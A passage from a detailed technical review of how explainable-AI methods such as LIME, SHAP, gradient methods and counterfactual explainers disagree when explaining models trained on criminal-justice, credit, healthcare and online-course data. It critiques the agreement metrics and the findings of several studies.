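The decline in rank agreement as $k$ rises is more informative, because the level expected by chance is the same for every $k$. Krishna and colleagues found this decline for all the models they trained on COMPAS, which means the explainers matched more often in the first places than in the later ones. Someone who reads only the first one or two features of an explanation will therefore see fewer conflicts over rank than someone who reads all seven.

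For the neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of explainers had a negative rank correlation for "multiple" defendants, meaning that the two explainers tended to rank features in opposite orders. "Multiple" could mean a handful of defendants or hundreds. As a rough guide, if a pair's correlations were normally distributed with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 (about the largest that the published standard errors allow), about 5% would be negative, or nearly 60 of the 1,198 defendants.

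The researchers tried a seventh explainer, L2X, which trains a second model to select the most informative features. It agreed poorly with all the others. Weighted rank agreement, which gives credit for near misses, was higher than plain rank agreement.

In an online study, 25 data scientists and researchers compared explanations of the neural network's predictions and noticed the same divide between pairs. Everyone who saw Gradient beside SmoothGrad thought the two agreed to some extent, while everyone who saw Gradient beside Integrated Gradients thought the two disagreed to some extent. Across all the pairs, 68% of the answers were "mostly disagree" or "completely disagree". That percentage doesn't measure how often explainers conflict in practice, because the researchers selected the cases by their level of agreement.

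### German Credit and the number of features

German Credit contains twenty features for each of 1,000 loan applicants, including credit history, bank balance and employment. The models predict whether an applicant has a low or high risk of default. Krishna and colleagues found the same pattern of agreeing and conflicting pairs as on COMPAS, with similar or stronger disagreement overall. For the logistic regression and the neural network, rank agreement and signed rank agreement were lower than on COMPAS for the top 25, 50, 75 and 100% of features.

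They suggest that rankings are less likely to match when there are more features, because more rankings are possible. This is true, but it largely restates that the chance level of rank agreement is lower on German Credit. A longer list also has more features with nearly equal scores, which easily swap places. Rank correlation tests the suggestion better, because its chance level is zero regardless of the number of features.

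Krishna and colleagues ran such a test in an appendix to the published version. They added two tabular datasets, Forest Cover Type with 54 features and Gas Concentration with 128, and compared the six explainers on one neural network per dataset. Neither rank correlation nor pairwise rank agreement changed drastically between 7 and 128 features, except that LIME and KernelSHAP had a substantially lower rank correlation with the other explainers on Gas Concentration. So having more features doesn't by itself make all explainers disagree more, though it may do so for these two, which depend on random perturbations. The evidence is limited, since there were only four datasets and they differed in much besides the number of features.

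Explainers that agree little on the ranking of twenty features can still agree on the main ones. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for comparing explanations, reports coherent patterns across explainers on German Credit for loan duration, loan amount, checking account status and some savings categories. It treats such agreement as a practical indicator that an explanation is robust, which is too strong a conclusion if the explainers share a baseline or an algorithm.

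In a separate comparison on credit-risk data, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that the global rankings from SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them differently. On those eight, Kendall's tau was 0.43 and Spearman's correlation 0.52, and with so few features neither differs significantly from zero. The most striking conflict doesn't affect either coefficient. LIME's most important feature, whether the applicant owns a home, came eleventh under SHAP, so it isn't among the eight shared features. Studies that compute correlations only on shared features should also report how far the other features moved.

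### News text and images

Krishna and colleagues repeated the comparison on AG News, a collection of news sentences. They trained an LSTM, a neural network that reads text word by word, to sort the sentences into four topics, and the six explainers scored every word in 7,600 test sentences. The explainers disagreed more than on the tabular data. With $k = 11$, about a quarter of the words in an average sentence, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1. This was still better than chance, which would give about 0.02 for a sentence of 44 words, but it means that the explainers placed few words at the same rank. LIME's rank correlation with the other explainers averaged 0.27, and KernelSHAP's only 0.11.

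Gradient and Gradient×Input conflicted on COMPAS, but on the news sentences they had a feature agreement of 0.61, well above the about 0.25 expected by chance. A list of compatible explainers based on tabular data may therefore not hold for text.

The image experiment used 1,449 test images and ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole segments of each image, such as the outline of an object, and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. The four gradient-based explainers scored single pixels and hardly agreed. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001, no better than chance.

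Krishna and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that disagreement depends on how finely the image is divided. Their experiment can't establish this, because the two comparisons use different explainers as well as different features. A direct test would add up the gradient-based scores within each segment and compare the totals. The high agreement on segments may also be partly due to how few segments there were. The scores of LIME and KernelSHAP stopped changing noticeably after 50 perturbations, which would be surprising if there were many segments to tell apart. With three segments, a random ranking reaches a rank agreement of one third on average.

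### Model complexity

On both COMPAS and German Credit, the explainers disagreed at least as much on the neural network as on the logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with the model's complexity. A more complex model is harder to approximate, and its features' contributions are harder to separate, so the explainers may make different errors.

Part of the difference follows from the formulas, however, without any explainer going wrong. The gradient of a logistic regression with coefficients $w_i$ is

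$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} = f(x)\,\big(1 - f(x)\big)\,w_i$$

The factor in front of $w_i$ is the same for every feature. SmoothGrad averages this factor over noisy copies of the input, which changes the size of the scores but not their order, so Gradient and SmoothGrad always rank the features identically. The same argument applies to Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. The methods in each pair therefore agree perfectly in rank on a logistic regression, but they may agree less on a neural network. Lower agreement shows that the network's slope varies from place to place, so it isn't evidence that either explainer has misdescribed the network.

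The tree models add little evidence on whether explainers disagree more when models are more complex. Krishna and colleagues found similar levels of disagreement for the random forest and the boosted trees, but that comparison covers only one pair of explainers and two models of similar complexity. In text experiments by Neely and colleagues, explainers agreed much less on DistilBERT than on the simpler BiLSTM, which is consistent with the idea. It remains plausible but untested, because neither study varied complexity on its own, for example by training a series of ever deeper networks on the same data.

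### A second comparison on COMPAS

Koenen and Wright repeated the COMPAS comparison with their own neural network and also found disagreement. Their network predicts whether a defendant reoffends within two years, whereas the first study used reoffending as an input. It has three hidden layers and scored an F1 of 74% on a fifth of the data held back for testing. F1 combines the share of predicted reoffenders who did reoffend with the share of reoffenders the network caught. They also compared a different set of explainers, all designed for neural networks, ranging from plain gradients to fast approximations of Shapley values. Since the explainers disagreed under these conditions too, the first study's result is unlikely to be due only to its model or its unusual choice of inputs.

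Kendall's tau and rank agreement compare how two explainers order the features for one defendant at a time. Koenen and Wright's most useful addition is a measure that takes one feature at a time and correlates two explainers' scores for it across all the defendants. By this measure, the explainers other than the plain gradient methods agreed closely, even though many of them ranked the features differently for individual defendants.

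A linear model shows how both results can hold at once. Gradient×Input gives a feature the score $w_i x_i$, and Integrated Gradients with the average defendant as its baseline gives $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, where $\bar{x}_i$ is the feature's average. For each feature, the two scores differ by the same amount for every defendant, so their correlation across defendants is exactly 1. But that amount varies between features, so the two methods can rank features differently for the same defendant. Koenen and Wright therefore attribute the disagreement mainly to baselines rather than to some explainers being better than others.

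The measure that matters depends on how the explanation will be used. An auditor who wants to know for which defendants age counted most can get much the same answer from several of these explainers, but a defendant who wants to know whether age counted for more than prior crimes may get different answers from them.

Two recent comparisons use COMPAS to judge the quality of explanations, but neither measures how often different explainers would give the same defendant different reasons. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) tests whether explanations describe a model's behaviour equally well for men and women. It uses comprehensiveness, which measures how far the prediction drops when the top features are removed, and sufficiency, which measures how well those features alone preserve the prediction. These metrics differed significantly by gender in 63% of the runs on COMPAS, and softer versions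 of them did so in under 40%. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) include COMPAS in a benchmark that compares LIME and another explainer, MAPLE, with two new methods for finding short linear explanations. They found that LIME's linear model systematically fails to reproduce the prediction it is meant to explain, while MAPLE regularly uses more features than the user allows.

### What a defendant or judge would see

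Suppose a logistic regression rates a young man as high risk. The coefficients and values below are invented, and each value is how many standard deviations he differs from the average defendant. For simplicity, the scores explain the log-odds, the weighted sum that the model converts into a probability.

| Feature | Coefficient (Gradient) | His value | Gradient×Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior crimes | +0.9 | +0.2 | +0.18 |
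| Age | −0.6 | −1.3 | +0.78 |
| Reoffended | +0.4 | +0.9 | +0.36 |
| Jail stay | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.09 |

Gradient ranks prior crimes first, while Gradient×Input ranks age first and prior crimes third. Age is negative under Gradient because being older would lower this man's risk score, and positive under Gradient×Input because being young has raised it. Both columns are correct, since Gradient shows which features the model is most sensitive to and Gradient×Input shows what makes his score differ from an average defendant's.

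A bar chart in a court file is unlikely to explain this. A judge who sees the first chart would think that the rating rests mainly on the man's criminal record, which the court already has and may well consider a fair basis, while one who sees the second would think that it rests mainly on his youth, which he can't change and which some courts might treat as a reason for leniency. His lawyer would respond to the first chart by checking whether the record lists the right number of prior crimes, but would do better to respond to the second by questioning whether age should count at all.

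The choice of baseline can also change the comparison. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) uses Integrated Gradients to compare two real defendants, a 22-year-old African-American man charged with petty theft, whom COMPAS rated as high risk, and a man with three prior offences, whom it rated as low risk. The second man serves as the baseline, so the attributions divide up the gap between the two predictions and explain why the first man scored higher. The features they highlight may differ from those in a comparison with the average defendant. Changing the model can also change the main reason for a prediction, as *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found for COMPAS defendants whom two models both rated as high risk.

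Misreading an explanation would do the most damage where race is concerned. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) argues that ProPublica's analysis relied on a flawed explanation. According to the paper, the reporters explained the COMPAS scores with a simpler model that depended linearly on race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race even after controlling for age and criminal history. But a model that imitates the scores may use race as a stand-in for information that only COMPAS has. The same caution applies to attributions from the models of Krishna and colleagues. If all six explainers ranked race as the most important feature, that would be good evidence that the researchers' model relies on race, but it would not establish that COMPAS does.

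## What comparisons on healthcare data found

COMPAS has seven features and German Credit has twenty, while a patient's medical record can contain thousands of diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, many of them closely related. The outcome that doctors want to predict is also often rare. In *Understanding the Size of the Feature Importance Disagreement Problem in Real-World Data* (2023), Markus, Fridgeirsson and colleagues developed a way to measure how much such properties of the data add to disagreement. They took two datasets from IPCI, a Dutch database of general practitioners' records, and two open datasets, and altered the data to study different elements of its complexity. Comparing altered versions of the same data is sounder than comparing different datasets such as COMPAS and German Credit.

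### Three rankings of one mortality model

The same group had already published an example of conflicting explanations on the Dutch records, in *Explaining patient-level prediction models using permutation feature importance and SHAP* (Markus, Fridgeirsson and colleagues, 2022). They trained a logistic regression to predict which patients aged 60 or over would die within 90 days of seeing their general practitioner. Of 289,082 patients, 5,623 (1.9%) died. The model used 50 features and had an AUC of 0.78, which means that if we pick at random one patient who died and one who survived, the model gives the higher risk to the one who died 78% of the time.

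The researchers ranked the features globally in three ways: by the model's coefficients, by permutation importance, and by KernelSHAP values averaged over a random sample of 1,000 patients. The table shows every feature that reached the top five in at least one ranking.

| Feature | Coefficients | Permutation | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected corneal ulcer, past 30 days | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Vascular disorder of the pelvis, past 30 days | 2 | 2 | 1 |
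| Affective psychosis, past 30 days | 3 | below 5 | 3 |
| Hypertensive disorder, past 30 days | 4 | below 5 | below 5 |
| Tumour in the chest, past 30 days | 5 | 5 | below 5 |
| Antibiotics for the skin, day of visit | below 5 | 3 | below 5 |
| Temozolomide (a cancer drug), past year | 13 | 4 | 11 |
| Goserelin (a cancer drug), past 30 days | 45 | 27 | 4 |
| Certain calcium channel blockers, past year | below 5 | below 5 | 5 |

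At $k = 5$, the coefficient ranking has a feature agreement of 0.6 with both permutation importance and SHAP, which have a feature agreement of 0.4 with each other. Two random rankings of 50 features would average 0.1, so all three pairs agree far better than chance. But goserelin is among the four most important features in one ranking and among the six least important in another.

The three rankings conflict partly because each method measures something different. The model's complexity can't be the cause, because all three describe the same linear model. Permutation importance here was based on accuracy, which changes only if shuffling a feature moves patients across the cut-off between predicted survival and predicted death. When only 1.9% of patients die, a model that predicts survival for everyone is already 98.1% accurate, so this measure may favour features that sharply raise the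 predicted risk for a few patients, as a drug for brain tumours might.

SHAP also takes into account how common a feature is. If a share $p$ of patients have a yes-or-no feature with coefficient $w_i$, the average size of its Shapley value, measured on the log-odds under the marginal rule, is

$$2p(1-p)\,|w_i|$$

The factor in front of the coefficient is 0.42 for a condition that 30% of patients have and 0.002 for one that affects one patient in a thousand. A rare condition with a large coefficient should therefore rank much lower under SHAP. Infected corneal ulcers are so rare that a random sample of 1,000 patients may include none, which makes their second place under SHAP puzzling. The researchers averaged the Shapley values and ranked features by absolute value, but they don't make clear whether they took absolute values before or after averaging. If they did so afterwards, positive and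 negative values would largely have cancelled out and the SHAP ranking would mean little.

The agreement of all three methods on two features should be interpreted cautiously. One of the two is an infected cornea, which few doctors would expect to be a leading sign that a patient will die within three months. Markus and colleagues warn that the listed features matter to this model and are not "risk factors". A later summary of their work, *Trade-offs in the design of explainable prediction models for health care* (Markus, Kors and colleagues, 2024), adds that clinical prediction models are unstable, both in which variables they include and in the signs of the coefficients. Explainers can therefore agree about a feature that another, equally reasonable model would not use.

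### A model with known importances

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, got round the lack of known correct attributions by explaining a model whose workings can be read off. They used answers from 442,067 people in a US health survey to predict who had ever been diagnosed with a heart attack, and trained ten models. One was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a learned curve for each feature and a limited number of terms for pairs of features:

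$$\text{log-odds} = b + \sum_i g_i(x_i) + \sum_{i,j} g_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Anyone can look up how much each term in this model added to a prediction, and averaging the sizes of these contributions over many people gives the model's exact global importances. This transparency barely reduced performance, since with the 37 features of the main screening set the model had an AUC of 0.843, compared with 0.844 for the best of the ten models.

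The researchers compared the exact ranking with the rankings from three explainers. The last column shows the percentage of feature pairs in the correct order, calculated from Kendall's tau assuming no ties.

| Explainer | Model explained | Samples | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the correct order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Explainable boosting machine | 25 | 0.724 | 86% |
| KernelSHAP | Explainable boosting machine | 500 | 0.870 | 93.5% |
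| LIME | Explainable boosting machine | Any number tried | about 0.63 | 81% |
| TreeSHAP | XGBoost | 10,000 | 0.884 | 94% |

Only the KernelSHAP and LIME scores measure the explainer alone, because those two methods explained the boosting machine whose importances served as the correct answer. TreeSHAP explained a different model, the decision-tree ensemble XGBoost, but the researchers still compared its ranking with the boosting machine's importances. The two models' predictions correlated at about 0.99, but models can make similar predictions while relying on different features, especially when the features are correlated. TreeSHAP could have been exactly right about XGBoost and still scored a tau of 0.884, so its slightly higher tau is no reason to prefer it to KernelSHAP.

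KernelSHAP's tau may have improved without its individual explanations becoming more accurate. TreeSHAP doesn't draw random perturbations, so its 10,000 samples must be people whose predictions it explained. If the same is true of KernelSHAP's samples, the low tau at 25 is partly due to the difficulty of estimating an average from 25 people, which would affect a perfect explainer too. KernelSHAP may also never reach a tau of 1, however many samples it uses. Shapley values split the contribution of a pair of features between the two, while the boosting machine has a separate term for it, so the two rankings can differ even when both are correct.

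LIME's result is harder to attribute to noise, since more samples did not help. Its ten most important features had a Jaccard index of 0.45 with the true ten. Bin Tareaf and colleagues describe this as getting roughly half of them wrong, but an index of 0.45 corresponds to about six correct features out of ten. A random list of ten from the 37 features would average 2.7 correct. LIME did much better than chance, but about four of the ten features it gave a clinician would still be wrong. One reason may be that its bin-based coefficients measure something other than the average size of a feature's contribution. If so, more sampling will not correct the error.

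A perfect explanation may still not reveal that a model is unsuited to its purpose. In the audit, the researchers first trained the models with two further features, a previous diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest scan. Both tend to follow from heart disease rather than precede it, and removing them lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05. Even if every explainer had correctly ranked angina near the top of the original models' features, those models would still have been of little use for finding people who don't yet know they are ill.

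### LIME and SHAP on small and large datasets

The largest contrast between datasets comes from a 2026 comparison by Minyeong Kim, who applied SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and accumulated local effects to four models on each of three datasets. The last two methods plot how the average prediction changes with one feature. The Spearman correlation between SHAP and LIME was 0.92 on Heart Disease, a dataset of 270 patients, and −0.47 on Adult Census, which has 48,842 people and is used to predict income.

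Kim attributes the contrast to the datasets' size and number of dimensions. The number of original features can hardly explain it, because the standard versions of the two datasets have 13 and 14. Adult Census becomes high-dimensional only when each category, such as each occupation, gets its own column. Separate columns could be a problem for an explainer that changes them independently, because it may create artificial people with two occupations or none.

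LIME's instability on Adult Census explains only part of the result. When Kim tested the stability of its top three features, the Jaccard index was 0.52, so about two of the three stayed the same. Rankings this unstable can't closely match another method's, but random noise pulls a correlation towards zero and doesn't make it negative. The value of −0.47 therefore suggests a systematic difference between the methods. It could also be due to chance if it was computed on only 14 features, because a correlation between 14 ranks has to exceed about 0.54 in size to be statistically significant.

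Krishna and colleagues' tests on up to 128 features support a narrower version of Kim's conclusion, in which more features are a problem mainly for explainers that rely on random perturbations, such as LIME and KernelSHAP.

SHAP and partial dependence correlated at 0.55 to 0.90 on all three datasets. Kim recommends them as a reliable pair for checking one another, but they are so closely related that their agreement adds little. In a model that adds up the effects of its features, the Shapley value under the marginal rule equals the height of the partial dependence curve above its average, so the methods must agree even if both misrepresent how the features work in real patients. A conflict between them would be informative, because it would suggest that features interact.

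Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in action*, used LIME and TreeSHAP to explain random forests on four medical datasets: Caesarean sections (26,284 rows and 24 columns), diabetic retinopathy (1,151 and 19), breast cancer (569 and 30) and early-stage diabetes (520 and 16). They also included TabNet, a neural network that produces its own feature scores. LIME and TreeSHAP agreed with each other more than either did with TabNet, which is unsurprising because they explained the same random forest, while TabNet's scores describe a different model. The agreement between LIME and TreeSHAP still varied between datasets.

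Their agreement score is also rather coarse. For each patient, they compute Spearman's correlation on the top two, three, four and five features and average the four results. With only two features, the correlation can only be 1 or −1, so swapping two nearly equal features changes it from 1 to −1, which by itself lowers the patient's score by 0.5. Two explanations with the same top features could therefore get only a modest average score.

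### Correlated and missing measurements

Features in medical data are often correlated. A patient with high blood pressure may have a recorded diagnosis, several readings and a prescription, and an explainer can attribute a prediction to any of them. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Salih, 2024) found that SHAP and LIME depended heavily on such correlations, and on the choice of model, when explaining predictions of who had had a heart attack. Kim tested the effect of correlation by adding to the Heart Disease dataset an artificial feature that had a correlation of 0.9 with an existing one. The feature that SHAP had ranked first dropped to seventh.

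Kim calls this a vulnerability of SHAP, but SHAP's result may have been correct. A model trained with the extra column can divide its reliance between both columns, so each matters less to the model. That would not mean the underlying measurement had become less important to the patient's health.

Overlapping measurements can also make two explanations look more different than they are. Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, in *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*, compared three rankings on each of two Australian hospital datasets, one for predicting whether a child would be readmitted within 30 days and one for predicting whether an adult on a ward would deteriorate within eight hours. They used the coefficients of a logistic regression, SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which traces a neural network's output back to its inputs layer by layer.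 Feature and rank agreement were "generally poor to moderate". These were the top five features for deterioration:

| Rank | SHAP | Regression coefficients | Deep Taylor decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length of stay | Length of stay | Level of consciousness |
| 2 | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen flow rate |
| 3 | Systolic blood pressure | Count of systolic readings | Number of measured events |
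| 4 | Number of recorded vital signs | Count of respiratory-rate readings | Number of recorded vital signs |
| 5 | Lowest oxygen saturation | Diastolic blood pressure | Oxygen saturation |

The regression and deep Taylor decomposition share only oxygen saturation, a feature agreement of 0.2, and SHAP shares two features with each of them. But all three lists include oxygen and some count of how often staff took measurements, which probably shows that the staff were already worried. A doctor would find the lists much more similar than the scores indicate. Grouping related features before computing agreement would show whether the explainers select different aspects of the patient's condition or only different columns that represent the same aspect.

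The remaining conflict can't be attributed to the explainers. SHAP appears to have explained a boosted-tree model and deep Taylor decomposition a convolutional neural network, while the coefficients belong to the regression. Because each ranking comes from a different model, the scores reflect differences between both explainers and models, in unknown proportions.

Kishore and Navaneethan (2026) describe a further problem, caused by missing values, in *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*. They merged two sources into 353,680 records, but only one source contained blood glucose and HbA1c, the measurements that doctors use to diagnose diabetes. They filled the gaps with the median in about 72% of the training records. Permutation importance then gave both measurements scores near zero, because shuffling a column that is mostly one repeated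 number changes little. A model trained only on records with the real measurements had an AUC of 0.978, compared with 0.848 for the merged data. A low score can therefore mean that a measurement was seldom recorded, even if it is useful for prediction when available.

Their figures for disagreement are much weaker evidence. On 12 features of one ensemble, the Spearman correlation was −0.46 between SHAP and permutation importance, 0.24 between SHAP and LIME, and 0.15 between permutation importance and LIME. None differs significantly from zero, as Kishore and Navaneethan acknowledge. They also report a smaller p-value for the correlation of 0.15 than for the one of 0.24, which is impossible with the same 12 features, and elsewhere they put the highest correlation at 0.11, not 0.24. High blood pressure ranks first under SHAP, eighth under LIME and twelfth under permutation importance, a conflict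 worth rechecking in a cleaner analysis.

### Rare diseases and balanced training data

When a disease is rare, developers often train the model on a sample balanced to contain equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. Rai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, examined how this affects explanations of lung cancer predictions. Their British primary-care data contained 8,412 patients with lung cancer and 1,390,070 without. They trained three types of model on samples in which the share of cancer patients ranged from 50% down to the original 0.6%, then used LIME and SHAP to explain the predictions for the same 100 test patients. With both explainers, the explanations of models trained on unbalanced data could differ significantly from those of models trained on balanced data.

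Each comparison keeps the explainer the same, so this disagreement is between models. This matters when reading the other healthcare studies, because two teams that use SHAP to explain the same disease may have balanced their data differently. The choice of explainer and the choice of model can also interact. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) compared three networks on chest X-rays and found that which network had the most stable explanations depended on which of two explainers was used.

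The numbers from Rai and colleagues also aren't directly comparable with those from COMPAS, because the formulas differ. Rai and colleagues divide the number of features with matching ranks by the number of features that appear in either list, while Krishna and colleagues divide it by $k$. If two top-five lists share three features, all at the same ranks, the first formula gives 3/7, or 0.43, and the second gives 3/5, or 0.6.

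### What clinical experts recognised

For the readmission model, Brankovic and colleagues compared the rankings with five predictors that senior healthcare administrators had suggested: earlier inpatient stays, earlier emergency visits, age, socioeconomic status and whether the stay lasted more than a day. They counted at least three of these in the top five for SHAP and for deep Taylor decomposition, but only one in the top five for the regression coefficients. This surprised them because clinicians trust regression models most. But the number of earlier inpatient stays ranked first in all three.

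SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition did equally well by the experts' standard but had only that one top-five feature in common, the lowest agreement of any pair on this dataset. Expert knowledge therefore couldn't show which was more faithful to its model. In a thesis with a similar limit, Dingle (2023) compared the coefficients and importances of transparent models with SHAP values for more complex ones on intensive-care data, and checked the results with a panel of clinical experts. Both kinds of model ranked clinically relevant variables highly. This is reassuring about the models, but it doesn't show which ranking is right, because the same relevant variables can be ordered in many ways.

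A more useful test would show clinicians two conflicting explanations of the same patient's prediction and record whether their decisions changed. Brankovic and colleagues compared only global rankings, and Qureshi and colleagues explicitly left clinicians out of their evaluation.

### Conclusions about groups of patients

A hospital may want to know whether adding sex or age to a model makes its explanations better or worse for particular groups, which doesn't require knowing the order of features for any single patient. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) measures this for Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and a sampling method for Shapley values. For each group, it computes sufficiency (how the prediction changes when only the top features are kept) and comprehensiveness (how it changes when they are removed). The benefit to a group is the improvement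 in these scores from a generic model to one that includes the personal information.

Explainers can agree on this benefit more easily than on a ranking. If two of them select the same top features in a different order, their scores are identical, because the test depends only on which features are kept. Subtracting one model's score from the other's also removes any error that affects both models equally. As a hypothetical example, suppose that keeping only the top features selected by one explainer changes the prediction for 20% of women under the generic model and 12% under the personalised one. With a second explainer, the figures are 30% and 23%. The scores differ considerably, but women gain with both explainers, by eight and seven percentage points.

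Such agreement would be stronger evidence if the explainers were less alike. All three can use the same baseline, and a poor baseline could bias their results in the same direction.

Cornelis and colleagues also prove that giving a model personal information can leave every group's accuracy unchanged while making explanations better for some groups and worse for others. In one of their examples, chest X-ray findings already predict pneumonia perfectly. Adding a white blood cell count changes no prediction, but the model now relies partly on each feature, so the top feature alone explains less.

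A hospital could detect such an effect only with enough patients in each group. Three yes-or-no attributes divide patients into eight groups, or about 34 people per group in a dataset the size of Heart Disease. Cornelis and colleagues derive a lower limit on the probability that a statistical test gives the wrong answer. They found that on some real datasets, no test could reliably establish whether every group had benefited.

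## What comparisons on education data found

Universities and online course platforms train models to predict which students will fail, so that a teacher or adviser can help them. The reasons behind a prediction matter because a student who avoids the quizzes needs different help from one who falls behind on the videos. The main comparison of explainers on such data is *Evaluating the Explainers* (2022), by Vinitra Swamy and four colleagues, who applied five explainers to models for five online courses from EPFL, a university in Lausanne.

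### Five explainers on five online courses

The courses lasted 10 to 15 weeks and covered signal processing (in two versions), geomatics, African cities and microcontrollers. The raw data included 75,992 students. The researchers left out those whose grades in the first two weeks implied a more than 99% chance of failing, which left 19,805.

Each course had its own BiLSTM, trained to predict the probability that a student would pass. The model read the weeks in both directions and took 42 features for each week, such as the time spent on quiz problems and the share of videos watched, so a ten-week course had 420 inputs per student. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on passing and on failing students, ranged from 90.9% to 97.4%.

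Three of the explainers were LIME, KernelSHAP and PermutationSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by going through an ordering of the features forwards and then backwards. The other two, DiCE and CEM, explain a prediction with altered versions of the student's data. DiCE searches for the smallest changes that would reverse the prediction. CEM, as used here, looks for features that must be absent for the prediction to stay the same. These searches took about 30 minutes per student, so the researchers explained predictions for only 100 students per course, half of whom had passed.

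They used principal component analysis as well as Spearman's correlation and the Jensen-Shannon distance. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which many lists of scores differ most. Plotting each list along the first two directions puts similar lists close together.

KernelSHAP and PermutationSHAP gave similar results on all three comparisons. The researchers included both as a check, because two estimates of Shapley values should agree. However, the two SHAP variants that Neely and colleagues tested on text did not. DiCE came closest to the SHAP pair, CEM was further away, and LIME was far from every other explainer in all five courses. The paper plots the results for each pair of explainers but gives no overall average.

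The explainers did agree somewhat on the main features. For the first signal-processing course, their five top-five lists contained 13 different features in total. Five lists drawn at random from the 42 features would contain about 20, or about 17 if we count the two SHAP variants as one list.

The conflict over timing matters more in practice because it could change when a teacher starts monitoring students. LIME gave high scores only to behaviour in the second half of that course, while CEM also picked out features from the first week, such as the share of videos watched.

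### A default setting in LIME

Part of LIME's distance from the others probably comes from its software, which limits explanations to ten features by default. *Trusting the Explainers* (Swamy, Du and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up study of teachers, kept this default and attributed LIME's short lists to it. The 2022 results show the same pattern of a few high scores.

With 420 inputs, a limit of ten leaves 410 tied at zero, and the ties restrict how high the correlation can go. Suppose LIME named exactly the same ten top inputs as SHAP, in the same order. If SHAP had no ties and each tied input received the average rank, Spearman's correlation would be

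$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{410\,(410^2-1)}{420\,(420^2-1)}} \approx 0.26$$

This setting therefore guarantees a low correlation, even when the two explainers agree perfectly on everything an adviser would read. The Jensen-Shannon distance has a similar problem. If one explanation divides its weight equally among ten inputs and another among all 420, the distance is 0.96 out of a possible 1. Rerunning LIME without the limit, or comparing only the top ten inputs, would show how much the explainers actually disagree.

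### Whether the explainer matters more than the course

In the principal component plot, the points grouped by explainer, not by course. The researchers concluded that the choice of explainer affects the importance scores much more than the model and data do. They suspected that an explainer may favour certain features regardless of the model.

The plot supports the first conclusion for these five courses, but the suspicion needs more evidence. LIME's few high scores and SHAP's many low ones would separate them on the plot even if both ranked the same feature first. The courses were also rather alike, since they came from one university and their models shared the same architecture and 42 features. If watching the videos and doing the quizzes predicts success in every course, a perfectly faithful explainer should give similar scores for all five.

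The course affected how well the explainers agreed. On the microcontroller course, all except LIME correlated strongly with one another. On the first signal-processing course, DiCE was much closer to the SHAP variants than to CEM. On the second, DiCE and CEM correlated equally well with the SHAP variants but less well with each other.

### Turning altered students into scores

To compare the explainers, the researchers had to turn every output into importance scores between 0 and 1. For LIME and SHAP, they dropped the signs and rescaled the scores. DiCE's software has its own function for this, which scores a feature by how many of the altered examples change it. For CEM, they multiplied the size of each change by the feature's standard deviation:

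$$\text{score}_i = |x_i - \tilde{x}_i| \cdot \sigma_i$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is the feature's value in the altered student and $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation across the students in the experiment. The formula is meant to account for how large a change is for that feature, but dividing by the standard deviation would do this better. Suppose CEM moves one feature by 0.2 and another by 0.1, and their standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.3. The formula scores the first 0.02 and the second 0.03, but dividing would rank the first higher, because it moved by two standard deviations and the second by only a third of one.

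Even a well-chosen conversion formula can produce disagreement with SHAP. In a linear model with coefficients $w_i$, if the search finds the nearest student, in straight-line distance, with a different prediction, each feature changes in proportion to $w_i$. The converted score is then proportional to $|w_i|\sigma_i$, so every student gets the same ranking. SHAP's score under the marginal rule has the size $|w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])|$, which is zero for any feature on which the student is average. The two methods can therefore disagree about individual students, but averaged over many students they would rank the features similarly, because a feature's typical distance from its mean grows with its standard deviation.

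The comparison also doesn't meet Sarpong and Commey's condition for an informative disagreement, which is that the methods share a baseline and value function. With DiCE and CEM, the altered version of each student's data acts as the baseline, so the baseline differs between students.

However, the conversion can't explain the largest gap, because LIME and SHAP went through the same simple rescaling and still differed more than DiCE and SHAP did. One could measure the conversion's effect by scoring the same altered student records with two formulas and comparing the rankings.

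### A check against the curriculum

The researchers then tried to find out which explanations were right. The instructor of the first signal-processing course supplied a map of the skills each week's material required. Week 5 built on weeks 3 and 4, and week 9 built on weeks 5 and 6. The researchers trained new models to predict whether a student would do better than average on the assignment in week 5 or week 9, using behaviour up to that week. They expected a good explainer to give high scores to behaviour in the prerequisite weeks.

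For week 5, LIME, PermutationSHAP and CEM all gave fairly high scores to some behaviour in week 4, such as the time between attempts at a quiz. For week 9, the results were weaker:

- LIME gave its highest scores to behaviour in week 9 itself, and moderately high ones to weeks 7 and 8.
- PermutationSHAP gave its highest scores to weeks 8 and 9, with somewhat raised scores for week 6.
- CEM mainly picked out week 9, and only one feature, time spent on videos, had a medium score in weeks 5 and 6.

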